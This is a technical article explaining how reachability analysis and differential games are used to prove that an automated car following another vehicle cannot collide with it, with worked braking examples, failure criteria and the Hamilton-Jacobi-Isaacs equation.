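# Reachability and differential games for safe car following by automated vehicles

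## What a safety guarantee for a following car says

In car following, one car travels behind another in the same lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead, called the lead car. Designers of an automated following car can try to prove that it will not hit the lead car, whatever the lead car does within stated limits. This is a stronger goal than good average behaviour. Such proofs use reachability analysis, the study of which situations a moving system can get into, and differential games, a branch of game theory in which the players steer a system continuously in time.

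The practical question is how close a car may follow when the car ahead might brake hard at any moment. The gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance between the two cars, in metres. Drivers often think in terms of time headway, which is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a two-second headway is a gap of 60 m. Headway is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it ignores relative speed (the lead car's speed minus the follower's). A 60 m gap is ample when both cars travel at 30 m/s, but if the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, the follower will close the gap in three seconds if neither car changes speed.

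Headway also doesn't account for how hard the cars can brake. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which is 75 m from 30 m/s at 6 m/s². This distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at half the speed needs a quarter of the distance. The follower does not have to keep the whole 75 m clear, because the lead car also moves forward while it brakes. The safe gap therefore depends on how the two cars' braking compares. *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems* (Godbole and Lygeros, 2000) describes a program that takes the speeds, accelerations and braking capabilities of two vehicles and returns the smallest spacing that guarantees no collision. The result was particularly sensitive to differences in braking capability and in initial speed.

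The running example is two cars that both travel at 30 m/s. The lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the automated car behind it at up to 6 m/s². When the analysis includes delay, the automated car's brakes take effect half a second after a change in the lead car's motion. The relative speed is zero, so the scene doesn't look alarming, but the car behind has the weaker brakes. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, also gave the follower weaker brakes in a worked example, with 5 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the vehicle ahead.

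### The other driver as an opponent

The automated car can measure its own speed, the gap and the relative speed, but it cannot control the lead car or know what that car's driver will do next. Tomlin and colleagues therefore treat the lead car's acceleration as an unknown disturbance that can take any value within bounds, which are the hardest braking and the hardest acceleration that the analysis allows. A designer could instead estimate what the driver will probably do, but this would show only that the automated car is probably safe. A guarantee has to cover every behaviour within the bounds, and a differential game can cover them all at once.

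Each player in the game controls one car's acceleration. One player seeks a collision and the other tries to avoid it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls the human-driven car the pursuer and the automated car the evader, the traditional names for these roles. The names are odd for car following, because the pursuer is in front and "catches" the evader by braking.

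Few drivers want to be hit from behind, but the safety analysis treats the driver ahead as an opponent. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If the controller stays safe against an opponent who always makes the worst possible reply to its actions, it stays safe against anything else the driver might do, whether out of malice or because there is a deer in the road. The paper also lets the opponent know the controller's current choice before replying, but not its future choices. No real driver has this advantage, so granting it errs on the side of caution.

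A car that always guards against the hardest possible braking keeps a longer gap than it usually needs. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, look for formulations that reduce the excess when a third car is involved. In *A Design Framework For Hierarchical, Hybrid Control*, Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry (1997) say the controller wins the game only if its requirements hold for every allowable disturbance; otherwise the disturbance wins. When the controller would lose, they suggest having the cars communicate and agree to restrict what each of them does, which leaves the disturbance fewer options. For example, if the lead car agreed never to brake harder than 5 m/s², the car behind could follow more closely, as long as the lead car kept to that limit.

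### Safe and unsafe sets

The state of the system is the set of numbers needed to work out what can happen next. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021), a study of one existing car-following controller, uses three numbers: the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the automated car's own speed. Each moment of a drive is then a point in three-dimensional space, and some of these points represent collisions.

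The unsafe set consists of all states from which the other driver can force a collision whatever the automated car does, including the collisions themselves. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. Even if the lead car holds its speed, an automated car braking at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 33 m to slow to 10 m/s without hitting it. This state is therefore unsafe, although the cars have not yet collided. Researchers also call the unsafe set the backward reachable set, because they find it by starting from the collisions and working backwards in time. All other states form the safe set. From each of them, the automated car can avoid a collision whatever the other driver does within the bounds.

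If the automated car is in the safe set and responds correctly, no allowed behaviour can cause a crash. Being in the unsafe set means only that some allowed behaviour can cause one. Tailgaters spend hours in the unsafe set, usually without crashing, because the driver in front never behaves in the worst way allowed.

Engineers compute the boundary between the sets from a partial differential equation. Tomlin and colleagues show that inside the safe set the automated car may choose any acceleration its engine, brakes and speed limit permit, so an ordinary controller can manage comfort or fuel use. On the boundary, the car must brake as hard as it can. They count the boundary as safe because the worst outcome from there is that the bumpers just touch at zero relative speed.

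### The guarantee and its conditions

Under every guarantee of this kind, no collision occurs if the state starts in the safe set, both cars stay within the bounds, the model fits the real cars, and the controller acts as prescribed. If any of these conditions fails, the proof no longer applies, though the car may still avoid a collision for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

Bansal and colleagues guarantee that their controller keeps the system in the safe set if it starts there. On a motorway, this starting condition may have to be met again many times an hour. When a car from the next lane cuts in 8 m ahead, the automated car has a new lead car and a new state, and the guarantee for the old lead car does not cover the new state. Lygeros and colleagues turn the condition into a rule for the planning software, which should not order a new manoeuvre unless the current state lies in the safe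 set for that manoeuvre.

Either car's assumed braking limit can be wrong. In the running example the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s², but a lead car that hits the vehicle ahead of it loses speed far faster than any brakes allow. Lygeros and colleagues account for this by letting the lead car's speed drop instantly, once, by a limited amount. Tomlin and colleagues do the same and set the limit at about 3 m/s. Allowing for this drop shrinks the safe set, and the guarantee still doesn't cover crashes that cause a larger drop. The automated car's own limit matters just as much, because a guarantee that assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² doesn't apply on ice, where it can't brake that hard.

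A model can be wrong about the cars even when every acceleration stays within the model's limits. Sensors can mismeasure the gap, and brakes take time to act. At 30 m/s, a car travels 15 m during a half-second braking delay, which a model with instant brakes ignores. Tomlin and colleagues describe aircraft manoeuvres derived by the same method as "proven to be safe within the limits of the models used", and the same qualification applies to cars.

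In *Driving Safely In Smart Cars*, Puri and Varaiya prove that a proposed automated highway is safe if the vehicles' physical controllers satisfy a set of constraints. They treat checking those constraints as a separate mathematical problem. This is sensible, but someone still has to do the checking. The guarantee does not cover a controller that eases off the brakes at the boundary of the safe set for the passengers' comfort.

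Most of these conditions are claims about vehicles, roads and drivers, which mathematics cannot establish, but the designer can choose how much to assume. With generous bounds on the lead car's behavior, the guarantee rarely lapses, but the gap often takes up more road than necessary. When a vehicle lacked information about braking capability, Godbole and Lygeros used the worst value in the range, and the estimated capacity of the highway fell sharply. When each vehicle had information about both its own braking capability and that of the vehicle ahead, estimated capacity was almost ten times that of manual driving.

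### Crash statistics and test results

A crash statistic, unlike a safety guarantee, measures how often collisions happen, or how severe they are, across a population of drives. Godbole and Lygeros produced both. Alongside the spacing program, they wrote a second program for platoons, which are groups of automated cars travelling a few metres apart, too close for the spacing guarantee to hold. It simulates an emergency stop, with braking capabilities drawn from a probability distribution, and records the collisions. In platoons of two or three cars, most impacts came at relative speeds below 3 m/s, which Godbole and Lygeros take as a threshold for safety. In platoons of five or seven, a substantial share exceeded that speed. They stress that these results are averages and need not hold for any specific run.

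Their figures cast doubt on a claim in California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, a fact sheet on a public demonstration in San Diego in August 1997. Eight Buicks drove 6.5 m apart at up to full highway speed, and the fact sheet says that even extreme braking could not cause a serious impact between cars so close together. Godbole and Lygeros found that in longer platoons it could, if the cars failed to coordinate their braking. The Buicks did coordinate, by radio, 50 times a second. The claim may therefore be defensible, but it depends on this coordination, a condition the fact sheet does not state alongside it.

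A test result records what happened on particular runs. R&D World reported a laboratory trial in which the engineers Del Vecchio and Verma ran two miniature vehicles on overlapping circular tracks, one autonomous and one driven by a volunteer. In 100 trials the vehicles entered the "capture set", the counterpart of the unsafe set, three times, and collided once. The other two times they avoided a collision by luck, as a tailgater might. If a guarantee had covered everything the volunteers might do, and all its conditions had been met, the vehicles would never have entered the set. Some behaviour or some part of the apparatus must therefore have fallen outside what the designers had allowed for.

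Even a hundred clean runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 3 in 100. Godbole and Lygeros point out that simulation and experiment can easily miss unsafe situations in a well-designed system, because such situations are rare. Testing does have one advantage over proof, which is that it includes the real brakes, sensors and road surface whether or not anyone thought to model them. This makes it the natural way to check the conditions a guarantee depends on.

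### From pursuit games to automated highways

The mathematics behind this kind of safety guarantee began with the problem of how a missile should chase an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely for the US Air Force, in 1948. His colleagues there were debating the problem, and every scheme failed against some manoeuvre by the target. He realised, as quoted in MacTutor's online biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, that nobody could find the best pursuit without also considering the best evasion. His first report on the subject, in 1951, included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. Fellow mathematicians told him the work was "Too hard" or "Not rigorous".

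Isaacs worked on the formal definition of such a game in *Differential Games II* (1954), but he published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his 1965 book, according to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. He called the players Pursuer and Evader in every game, and later admitted that this led some readers to think the subject was only about chases. He had also studied collision avoidance between aircraft and between ships, as extracts from his preface in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* show. The two players cooperate in these problems, and he found that the same mathematics applied once both were trying to maximise the same thing.

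Interest in safe car following came from traffic congestion. California's transport department and the University of California, Berkeley set up the PATH programme in 1986, according to *Automated Highway Systems* (1997). The programme aimed to fit more vehicles into each lane by letting computers drive them close together. Short gaps made safety an urgent question, and in the 1990s this research produced several of the proofs described above. The proofs relied heavily on hand calculation. Lygeros and colleagues judged the standard equations unusable for their version of the problem, so they guessed the best play for both cars and then proved the guess correct.

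Guessing works when the physics is simple. For harder problems, researchers turned to level-set methods, which numerically represent a set's boundary as the zero contour of a function and track it across a grid. Tomlin and colleagues reported in 2000 that one iteration of an aircraft problem, on about 90,000 grid points, took about 75 minutes on their workstation. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a formulation of reachable sets for continuous games that papers on automated driving still cite, including *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). The computation these grid methods need grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Bansal and colleagues warn, but two cars in one lane need only three variables.

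## Writing car following as a game

The designer has to write car following as a game before computing a safe set. Each modelling choice moves the set's boundary, sometimes by a lot, and a badly written game still produces a plausible-looking set.

### The state and the equations of motion

Let x be the gap, r the relative speed and v the automated car's own speed. The lead car's speed is then v + r, so it needs no variable of its own. Let u be the automated car's acceleration and d the lead car's. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* gives the motion in three equations:

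- dx/dt = r
- dr/dt = λ(v + r)·d − λ(v)·u
- dv/dt = λ(v)·u

The gap grows when the lead car is faster, and the relative speed changes with the difference between the two accelerations. The factor λ equals 1 while a car's speed is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a braking car stops and stays at rest instead of reversing.

The model needs an absolute speed because of the floor at zero speed. If braking could go on forever, the gap and relative speed would be enough, because only the difference between the accelerations would affect them. But braking ends at standstill, and how soon it ends depends on speed. For example, suppose two cars travel at equal speeds with a 10 m gap, the brakes of the running example and no delay. At 10 m/s, the lead car stops in 6.25 m and the automated car in about 8.3 m, so the gap shrinks by about 2 m and the cars don't collide. At 30 m/s, the distances are 56.25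 m and 75 m, so the automated car would need a gap of 18.75 m, and 10 m is unsafe.

The game's state can include either car's speed. *Safe Platooning in Automated Highway Systems* (Alvarez and Horowitz, 1997) keeps the lead vehicle's speed, while *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) uses the gap and both speeds, which gives the same information.

Read literally, the switch never lets a stopped car pull away again. This does no harm if the automated car is free to respond as well as it can, because a lead car that stays put is at least as dangerous as one that drives off. But it could hide stop-and-go problems in a controller whose responses are fixed. The switch is also discontinuous at zero speed, whereas *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) assumes that the rates of change vary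 continuously with the state. Replacing the switch with a steep ramp below 0.1 m/s satisfies this assumption and changes the stopping distance by less than a millimetre.

### Inputs and their bounds

The players can change their accelerations instantly within the bounds, so a car whose input is acceleration can go from full throttle to full braking with no delay.

Braking force takes time to build up, and Alvarez and Horowitz model this in two ways. The first keeps acceleration as the input and adds a pure delay between the command and full braking. The second uses jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, as the input for both vehicles. Each vehicle's acceleration then becomes part of the state, which grows from three variables to five.

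Alvarez and Horowitz find that the pure-delay and limited-jerk models give similar results if the delay equals the time a jerk-limited vehicle needs to go from full acceleration to full braking. With their limits of 2.5 m/s² for acceleration, 5 m/s² for braking and 50 m/s³ for jerk, this takes 0.15 s. The results still differ because a vehicle under a pure delay may keep accelerating fully for the whole 0.15 s, which leaves it about 1.1 m/s faster than if it had braked fully from the start. Under limited jerk, its acceleration falls steadily over the same interval and the excess speed is half as large, so the safe set needs a smaller buffer.

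The jerk model takes more computation. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were "slow but feasible". Lygeros and colleagues used four dimensions in their PATH game, with jerk as the automated car's input and acceleration as the lead car's. Only the lead car can then brake instantly, which is a cautious assumption.

The jerk bound should be a physical limit. Lygeros and colleagues take 2.5 m/s³ as the limit for passenger comfort, and at that rate reaching full braking would take 3 s instead of 0.15 s. If a designer uses the comfort limit by mistake, the computed unsafe set will be for a car that never makes an emergency stop.

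Designers can also treat uncertain quantities, such as the slope of the road, as extra inputs that the opponent controls. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this may be too pessimistic for quantities that are constant or change slowly, because the opponent can change them from one moment to the next. In the game, for example, the opponent could tilt the road downhill just as the automated car starts to brake.

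### What counts as failure

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the term failure set for the states that the system must never enter. The designer chooses this set, and the unsafe set follows from it.

The simplest failure set contains every state in which the gap is zero or less, though both Lygeros and colleagues and Tomlin and colleagues count a gap of exactly zero as safe. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the mathematics generally requires the failure set to include its boundary, so a gap of exactly zero counts as failure. They add that practitioners need not worry about such technicalities, and here the two conventions differ only on that boundary.

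Defining failure as contact is lenient, because it permits any gap from which the automated car can still avoid a crash. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* instead defines failure as the distance falling below a fixed threshold. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* also tries a minimum time headway of 0.4 s, the shortest in its driving data. This forbids gaps under 12 m at 30 m/s but still allows the bumpers to touch at standstill.

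Alvarez and Horowitz, who build on earlier PATH work, permit light contact. They define an impact as unsafe if its closing speed is at or above a set threshold, which is 3 m/s for vehicles joining or leaving a platoon and zero for ordinary following. The 3 m/s figure is based on A. Hitchcock's analysis of crash data, which found no probability of deaths or serious injuries at impact speeds up to 3.3 m/s.

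The table gives the starting gaps that each criterion accepts when both cars travel at 30 m/s, there is no delay, and both brake fully at once.

| Failure criterion | Lead car brakes at 8 m/s², automated car at 6 m/s² | Both brake at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | above 18.75 m | any gap above zero |
| Gap below 2 m | at least 20.75 m | at least 2 m |
| Headway below 0.4 s | at least 19.2 m | at least 12 m |
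| Contact at 3 m/s or more | below 2.25 m or above 18 m | any gap |

The headway criterion adds only half a metre to the gap required by the contact criterion when the cars have unequal brakes, because the automated car has almost stopped by the time the gap becomes small. It adds 12 m when the brakes are equal. In that case, the contact criterion would let the cars drive at 30 m/s a centimetre apart, which is safe only if the model is exactly right.

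Under the impact-speed criterion, the acceptable gaps are either very short or long. If the gap is very short, the cars touch before much difference in speed has built up, and if it is long, the automated car has almost stopped by the time it hits the car ahead. Gaps in between lead to harder impacts, with a gap of about 14 m giving an impact speed of 7.5 m/s. This is the reasoning behind grouping cars closely in platoons and leaving large spaces between the platoons.

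This criterion also changes what the worst lead driver would do. If any contact counts as failure, the lead car does most harm by braking at once. If light contact is allowed, it may do more harm by accelerating first to open the gap, then braking. Alvarez and Horowitz discuss an example in which the lead platoon starts a centimetre ahead and is already pulling away at 3 m/s. The platoon behind can't accelerate hard enough to stay close, so it ends up in the dangerous middle range of gaps.

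A designer who permits light contact also has to model what happens after it. Alvarez and Horowitz assume that vehicles of equal mass bounce off each other without losing energy and that their brakes still work afterwards. Since a bump can push one vehicle towards the next, they don't let adjacent platoons join or split at the same time. The guarantee depends on these conditions, which a designer who forbids all contact doesn't need.

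### Who knows what

A game also needs a rule about what each player knows. Mitchell and colleagues compare four possibilities:

- In open-loop play, both players fix their whole acceleration schedules at the start.
- With state feedback, each player responds to the current state.
- With nonanticipative strategies, the opponent also knows the automated car's present input, but none of its future ones.
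- With anticipative strategies, the opponent knows the future inputs as well.

The opponent, here the lead car, uses nonanticipative strategies. If two plans for the automated car are identical up to some moment, the lead car's replies to them must also be identical up to that moment. For example, if one plan brakes for four seconds and the other brakes for two seconds and then coasts, the lead car must behave the same way against both for the first two seconds. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* explains this correctly in words, but its printed formula compares the plans over all time, which would let the lead car's replies depend on what the automated car does later.

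State feedback would describe real controllers better, but Mitchell and colleagues say it is harder to turn into a partial differential equation. They therefore give the opponent the extra information, which can make the computed unsafe set too large but never too small.

Knowing the other player's present action, which *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) describes as "a slight edge", gives no advantage in car following because the two cars' accelerations enter the equations as separate terms. The lead car's most harmful acceleration therefore doesn't depend on what the automated car is doing at that instant. Online notes from the CMU Intent Lab explain more generally that state feedback is enough when the inputs separate in this way. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) defines two values of the game, one for each choice of which player gets the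 edge, and the choice doesn't matter when the two values agree.

Fixing both cars' plans in advance is a poor model of driving. If the automated car has to reveal its plan first, it can't respond to brake lights, and the only plan it can rely on is an immediate emergency stop. If the lead car reveals its plan first, the automated car may have three seconds' warning of a hard stop.

If failure means contact, both versions would give the same unsafe set, because braking fully at once is the lead car's most harmful schedule and the automated car's best one, whatever the other does. But the guarantee would apply to a car that makes an emergency stop on every drive, or to one that can foresee what the driver ahead will do. In other games, what a player knows can affect how well it does. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) describes a case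 where one player has two equally good options and the other can respond optimally only by knowing which one the first player picks.

### The max-min problem

With contact as the failure, the value function is

V(x, r, v) = min over δ, max over u, min over t ≥ 0, of x(t)

where δ is the lead car's nonanticipative strategy, x(t) is the gap after t seconds, and the drive starts from the state (x, r, v). In words: the lead car chooses a rule for replying to the automated car, to make the outcome as small as possible. The automated car, knowing the rule, chooses its accelerations to make the outcome as large as possible. The outcome is the smallest gap that ever occurs.

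*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) writes the value with the opponent's strategy first. Other papers, including *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, also use a shorthand with the maximum over u first and the minimum over d second. Both forms describe the same play, because the lead car commits to its rule before the game starts but, at each instant, applies it to an input that the automated car has already chosen.

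Hirsch and colleagues count a state as safe if V is above zero and unsafe otherwise. In the running example without delay, a 40 m gap has a value of 21.25 m, the distance left between the cars after both have stopped. A 10 m gap has a value of −8.75 m, so the cars in the model would overlap by 8.75 m.

To use a different failure criterion, the designer replaces x(t) with another margin. For a minimum headway h, the margin is x − h·v. For impacts at 3 m/s or more, it is the larger of x and 3 + r, which is zero or less only when the cars are in contact and closing at that speed or faster. If the automated car's controller is already fixed, there is no maximisation, and the problem is to find the smallest gap the lead car can cause.

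### Modelling errors and how they show

Most modelling errors can be detected in the computed set, and the running example can be used to check for them. With both cars at 30 m/s, no delay and failure defined as contact, the boundary should lie at a gap of 18.75 m.

If the designer leaves out the speed floor, the boundary keeps moving outwards as the time horizon grows. The lead car's velocity relative to the automated car keeps falling by 2 m/s every second, even after both should have stopped. A 100 m gap closes in ten seconds, by which time the lead car is reversing at 50 m/s.

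If the horizon is too short, the calculated boundary distance is too small. The automated car needs five seconds to stop, and a three-second horizon puts the boundary at 9 m. Lengthening the horizon moves the boundary outwards until it settles at 18.75 m.

To establish safety, a solver must check for failure throughout the horizon, not only at its end. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the states from which the opponent can force a failure at exactly the final time from those where it can do so at any time up to then. Suppose the automated car has the better brakes, 8 m/s² against 6 m/s², and is travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m behind a lead car at 25 m/s. If both brake fully, they overlap by 1.25 m after 2.5 seconds. But the model lets the cars pass through each other and come to rest 0.8 m apart, so a check only at the end would classify this case as safe.

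Swapping the maximum and the minimum by mistake produces the states from which the automated car could ram a lead car that is trying to escape. Changing the lead car's braking limit reveals the error. Raising the limit from 8 to 9 m/s² should move the boundary from 18.75 m to 25 m, but in the swapped game the boundary doesn't move, because a fleeing car doesn't brake. A wrong sign on the relative speed is easier to spot, because states where the cars are closing fast then count as safer.

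Under the impact-speed criterion, the game must end, or the speeds must change, at first contact. In the running example, cars that start 1 m apart touch after one second at a closing speed of 2 m/s, which is allowed. If the calculation continues past contact, their closing speed exceeds 3 m/s while they overlap, and the solver records a failure. The computed safe set then omits the safe gaps below 2.25 m.

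## Solving the game by hand and by computer

A designer can solve the car-following game by hand if contact counts as failure and the brakes act immediately. Most other versions need a computer, but the hand solution is still useful for checking that a solver gets the easy game right before trusting it on a harder one.

### Why both cars should brake fully

Let b_L be the lead car's hardest braking, b_A the automated car's, and v_L the lead car's speed, which is v + r. Whatever the lead driver does within the bounds, the car's speed after t seconds is at least the larger of v_L − b_L·t and zero. Full braking from the start gives exactly this speed, so no allowed behaviour can make the lead car slower at any moment. Since distance is speed added up over time, no allowed behaviour can leave it further back either. The same argument applies to the automated car, with v and b_A in place of v_L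 and b_L.

The gap after t seconds is the starting gap, plus the distance the lead car has travelled, minus the distance the automated car has travelled. In the game, the lead car minimizes the gap and the automated car maximizes it, so both should travel as short a distance as possible. Full braking minimizes the distance each car has travelled at every instant, so it is also the best strategy for both cars when the game is scored by the smallest gap over the whole drive.

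In game theory, a saddle point is a pair of behaviours in which neither player can gain by changing its own alone. Full braking by both cars is an unusually strong saddle point, because each car's choice is best whatever the other does. The proof holds only if any contact counts as failure, because the lead car can gain by accelerating first if light contact is permitted.

### The safe gap without delay

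When both cars brake fully, the relative speed changes at a constant rate, b_A − b_L, until one of them stops. In the running example this rate is −2 m/s², so the gap shrinks by t² metres in t seconds. The lead car stops after 3.75 s. By then the gap has shrunk by about 14.1 m and the automated car is still travelling at 7.5 m/s, from which it needs another 4.7 m to stop. The total is 18.75 m, which is also the difference between the two stopping distances:

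v²/(2b_A) − v_L²/(2b_L) = 900/12 − 900/16 = 75 − 56.25 = 18.75 m

This formula works whenever the automated car's brakes are no stronger than the lead car's. The relative speed then never rises before the lead car stops, so once the gap starts to shrink it keeps shrinking until the automated car stops. If the formula gives a negative number, the cars are closest at the start and any gap above zero is enough.

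The formula can be wrong when the automated car has stronger brakes than the lead car. Suppose the automated car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lead car travels at 28 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If both brake fully, the automated car takes one second to lose its extra 2 m/s and gains 1.0 m on the lead car in that time, so it needs an initial gap of more than 1.0 m. After that second, the gap widens. The formula subtracts the lead car's stopping distance of about 65.3 m from the automated car's 56.25 m and gives −9.1 m, which wrongly implies that any gap is safe.

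Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the following-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule-based scheme for automated driving. They found that the formula compared only the cars' stopping positions, so it missed collisions that happen before the cars stop.

The general result has two cases:

- If v > v_L, b_A > b_L and v/b_A < v_L/b_L, the gap must exceed (v − v_L)²/(2(b_A − b_L)).
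- Otherwise, the gap must exceed v²/(2b_A) − v_L²/(2b_L), or zero if that is negative.

The value function V is the current gap minus this required gap.

The third condition in the first case, that the automated car would stop before the lead car does, is easy to leave out. Suppose the lead car in the last example travels at 20 m/s instead of 28. The calculated speeds become equal after five seconds, but both cars have stopped by then. The stopping distances give the right answer, about 22.9 m, while the other expression gives 25 m. The correction by Koopman and colleagues takes the larger of the two whenever the rear car is faster and has better brakes, so with no response time it would require 25 m here. This error is harmless because it only makes the gap longer than necessary.

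In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff proved both formulas in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They divide the problem according to where the automated car would stop:

- If it would stop short of the lead car's present position, there is no collision.
- If it would stop at or beyond the place where the lead car stops, there is a collision.
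- If it would stop between the two, the conditions in the first case above decide.

The whole formula has seven variables, apparently too many for an automatic procedure in another proof program, so the cases were worked through manually. The checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision follows. Rizaldi and Immler (2026) published the proof under the same title in an online archive.

This proof assumes that both cars brake fully and that the automated car reacts instantly, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not show that full braking is the worst the lead car can do. That claim still depends on the argument about which car is furthest back.

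### A saddle point for cars with limited jerk

The same argument works for braking that builds up gradually, as in the jerk-controlled PATH game of Lygeros and colleagues. They ruled out the standard equations because their game is scored by the smallest gap at any time, whereas classical differential games are usually scored by a running total or a final value.

The guess for the automated car is to apply the most negative jerk until it reaches full braking, and then keep braking fully. The lead car brakes fully until it stops. The opponent also controls two collisions, and in the guess both happen at time zero. In one, the lead car hits the vehicle ahead of it and loses speed. In the other, a third vehicle hits the automated car from behind and pushes it forward.

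The guess is verified by holding one side's play fixed and varying the other's. With the opponent's play fixed, no other jerk schedule gives the automated car a lower acceleration at any moment, because its acceleration first falls as fast as the jerk limit permits and then stays at its minimum. Its speed is therefore also as low as possible throughout, so any change to the schedule leaves the gap the same or smaller.

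With the automated car's strategy fixed, the opponent cannot slow the lead car faster than by an immediate collision followed by full braking. The lead car cannot reverse once it has stopped, so any change by the opponent leaves the gap the same or larger. Together, the two results make the guess a saddle point.

To find the safe set, Lygeros and colleagues need to compute only one trajectory from each starting state. The cars are closest at the start, when the automated car stops, or at a moment when their speeds are equal. Such moments are few, so a computer can check the gap at each. The researchers preferred this method to the exact formula, which they call "rather messy". They plot the boundary of the safe set for starting gaps of 20, 30 and 40 m, with the automated car at speeds from 10 to 25 m/s and accelerations from −5 to 5 m/s². For each combination, the plot shows the highest safe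 closing speed, which is lower for smaller gaps.

A physical limit on jerk increases the safe gap only slightly. With Alvarez and Horowitz's limit of 50 m/s³, the automated car in the running example can reach full braking in 0.12 s. If no collisions are allowed, the safe gap rises from 18.75 m to about 20.5 m.

Collisions make the safe set harder to interpret, because a crash changes a car's speed instantly and can move the state well outside the set. The original set allows for two collisions, and the opponent has now used one, so the automated car is still safe if it keeps braking as prescribed. After one collision, the closing speed it can tolerate rises by the largest speed change the game allows in a collision. After both, the total increase is twice that amount.

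### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Many games have no single behaviour that is best at every instant, which makes it harder to guess the solution and prove it correct. The alternative is to compute the value function from an equation. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a "game of kind", whose outcome is yes or no, into a "game of degree", whose outcome is a number. The number is also easier to compute, because it varies smoothly across most states, while a yes-or-no answer changes abruptly.

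Let τ be the length of the horizon in seconds, and let V be the smallest gap that occurs within τ seconds under best play by both cars. While both cars are moving, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for car following is

∂V/∂τ = min(0, H), with V = x when τ = 0,

where

H = (∂V/∂x)·r + min over d of (∂V/∂r)·d + max over u of (∂V/∂v − ∂V/∂r)·u

The condition at τ = 0 says that with no time left, the smallest gap is the current one.

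H, called the Hamiltonian, comes from looking one short step ahead. Suppose the designer knows V for a horizon of τ seconds and wants it for τ + δ seconds, where δ is small. During the first δ seconds, the gap changes by r·δ, the relative speed by (d − u)·δ and the automated car's speed by u·δ. The known V applies from the new state. When each car chooses its best acceleration, multiplying each change by the slope of V in that direction and adding the results gives δ·H.

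The "min with zero" is needed because V records the smallest gap. A longer horizon includes all the moments of a shorter one, so extending the horizon can't raise the smallest gap. If a lead car is 10 m ahead and pulling away at 3 m/s, H is 3 m/s at τ = 0. Without the minimum, the computed value would rise above 10 m, even though the gap was 10 m at the start. With the minimum, it stays at 10 m. This term lets the equation handle outcomes like the smallest gap, for which Lygeros and colleagues had ruled it out.

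In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) write the general equation with time running forward to a fixed final time, as most papers do. This reverses the sign of the time derivative, but the calculation is the same.

Each car's best acceleration depends on the sign of its multiplier in H. The lead car's acceleration d is multiplied by ∂V/∂r. To minimize H, the lead car should brake as hard as possible if ∂V/∂r is positive and accelerate as hard as possible if it is negative. The automated car's acceleration u is multiplied by ∂V/∂v − ∂V/∂r, because speeding up raises its own speed and lowers the relative speed by the same amount. If this multiplier is negative, the automated car should brake fully. Intermediate braking is never better than both extremes. When the multiplier is zero, every choice is equally good. This happens, for example,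 when the gap is already at its smallest and will only grow.

The hand solution satisfies this equation. In the running example, differentiating the stopping-distance formula gives multipliers equal to the two cars' stopping times, with a minus sign for the automated car: v_L/b_L = 3.75 s for the lead car and −v/b_A = −5 s for the automated car. An extra 1 m/s of lead-car speed therefore adds about 3.75 m to the smallest gap, and an extra 1 m/s of the automated car's speed removes about 5 m. With these signs, both cars brake fully. The relative speed is zero, so H = −3.75 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 0, and lengthening the horizon further does not change the result.

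V can have kinks, where its slope is undefined. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², a slightly slower lead car reduces the smallest gap by 5 m for each metre per second of difference, but a slightly faster one does not increase it. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution, the viscosity solution, which allows kinks. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* proves that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution, under weaker assumptions than earlier work. Without this uniqueness, a solver might converge to a function that satisfies the equation but does not describe the gap.

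### Computing backwards on a grid

A solver stores V at the points of a grid that covers the gap, the relative speed and the automated car's speed. At the start, V at each point equals the gap there. The solver then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the slopes of V at each point from neighbouring points.
2. Choose both accelerations from the signs of the multipliers and calculate H.
3. Replace H with zero wherever it is positive.
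4. Multiply H by a short time step and add the result to V.

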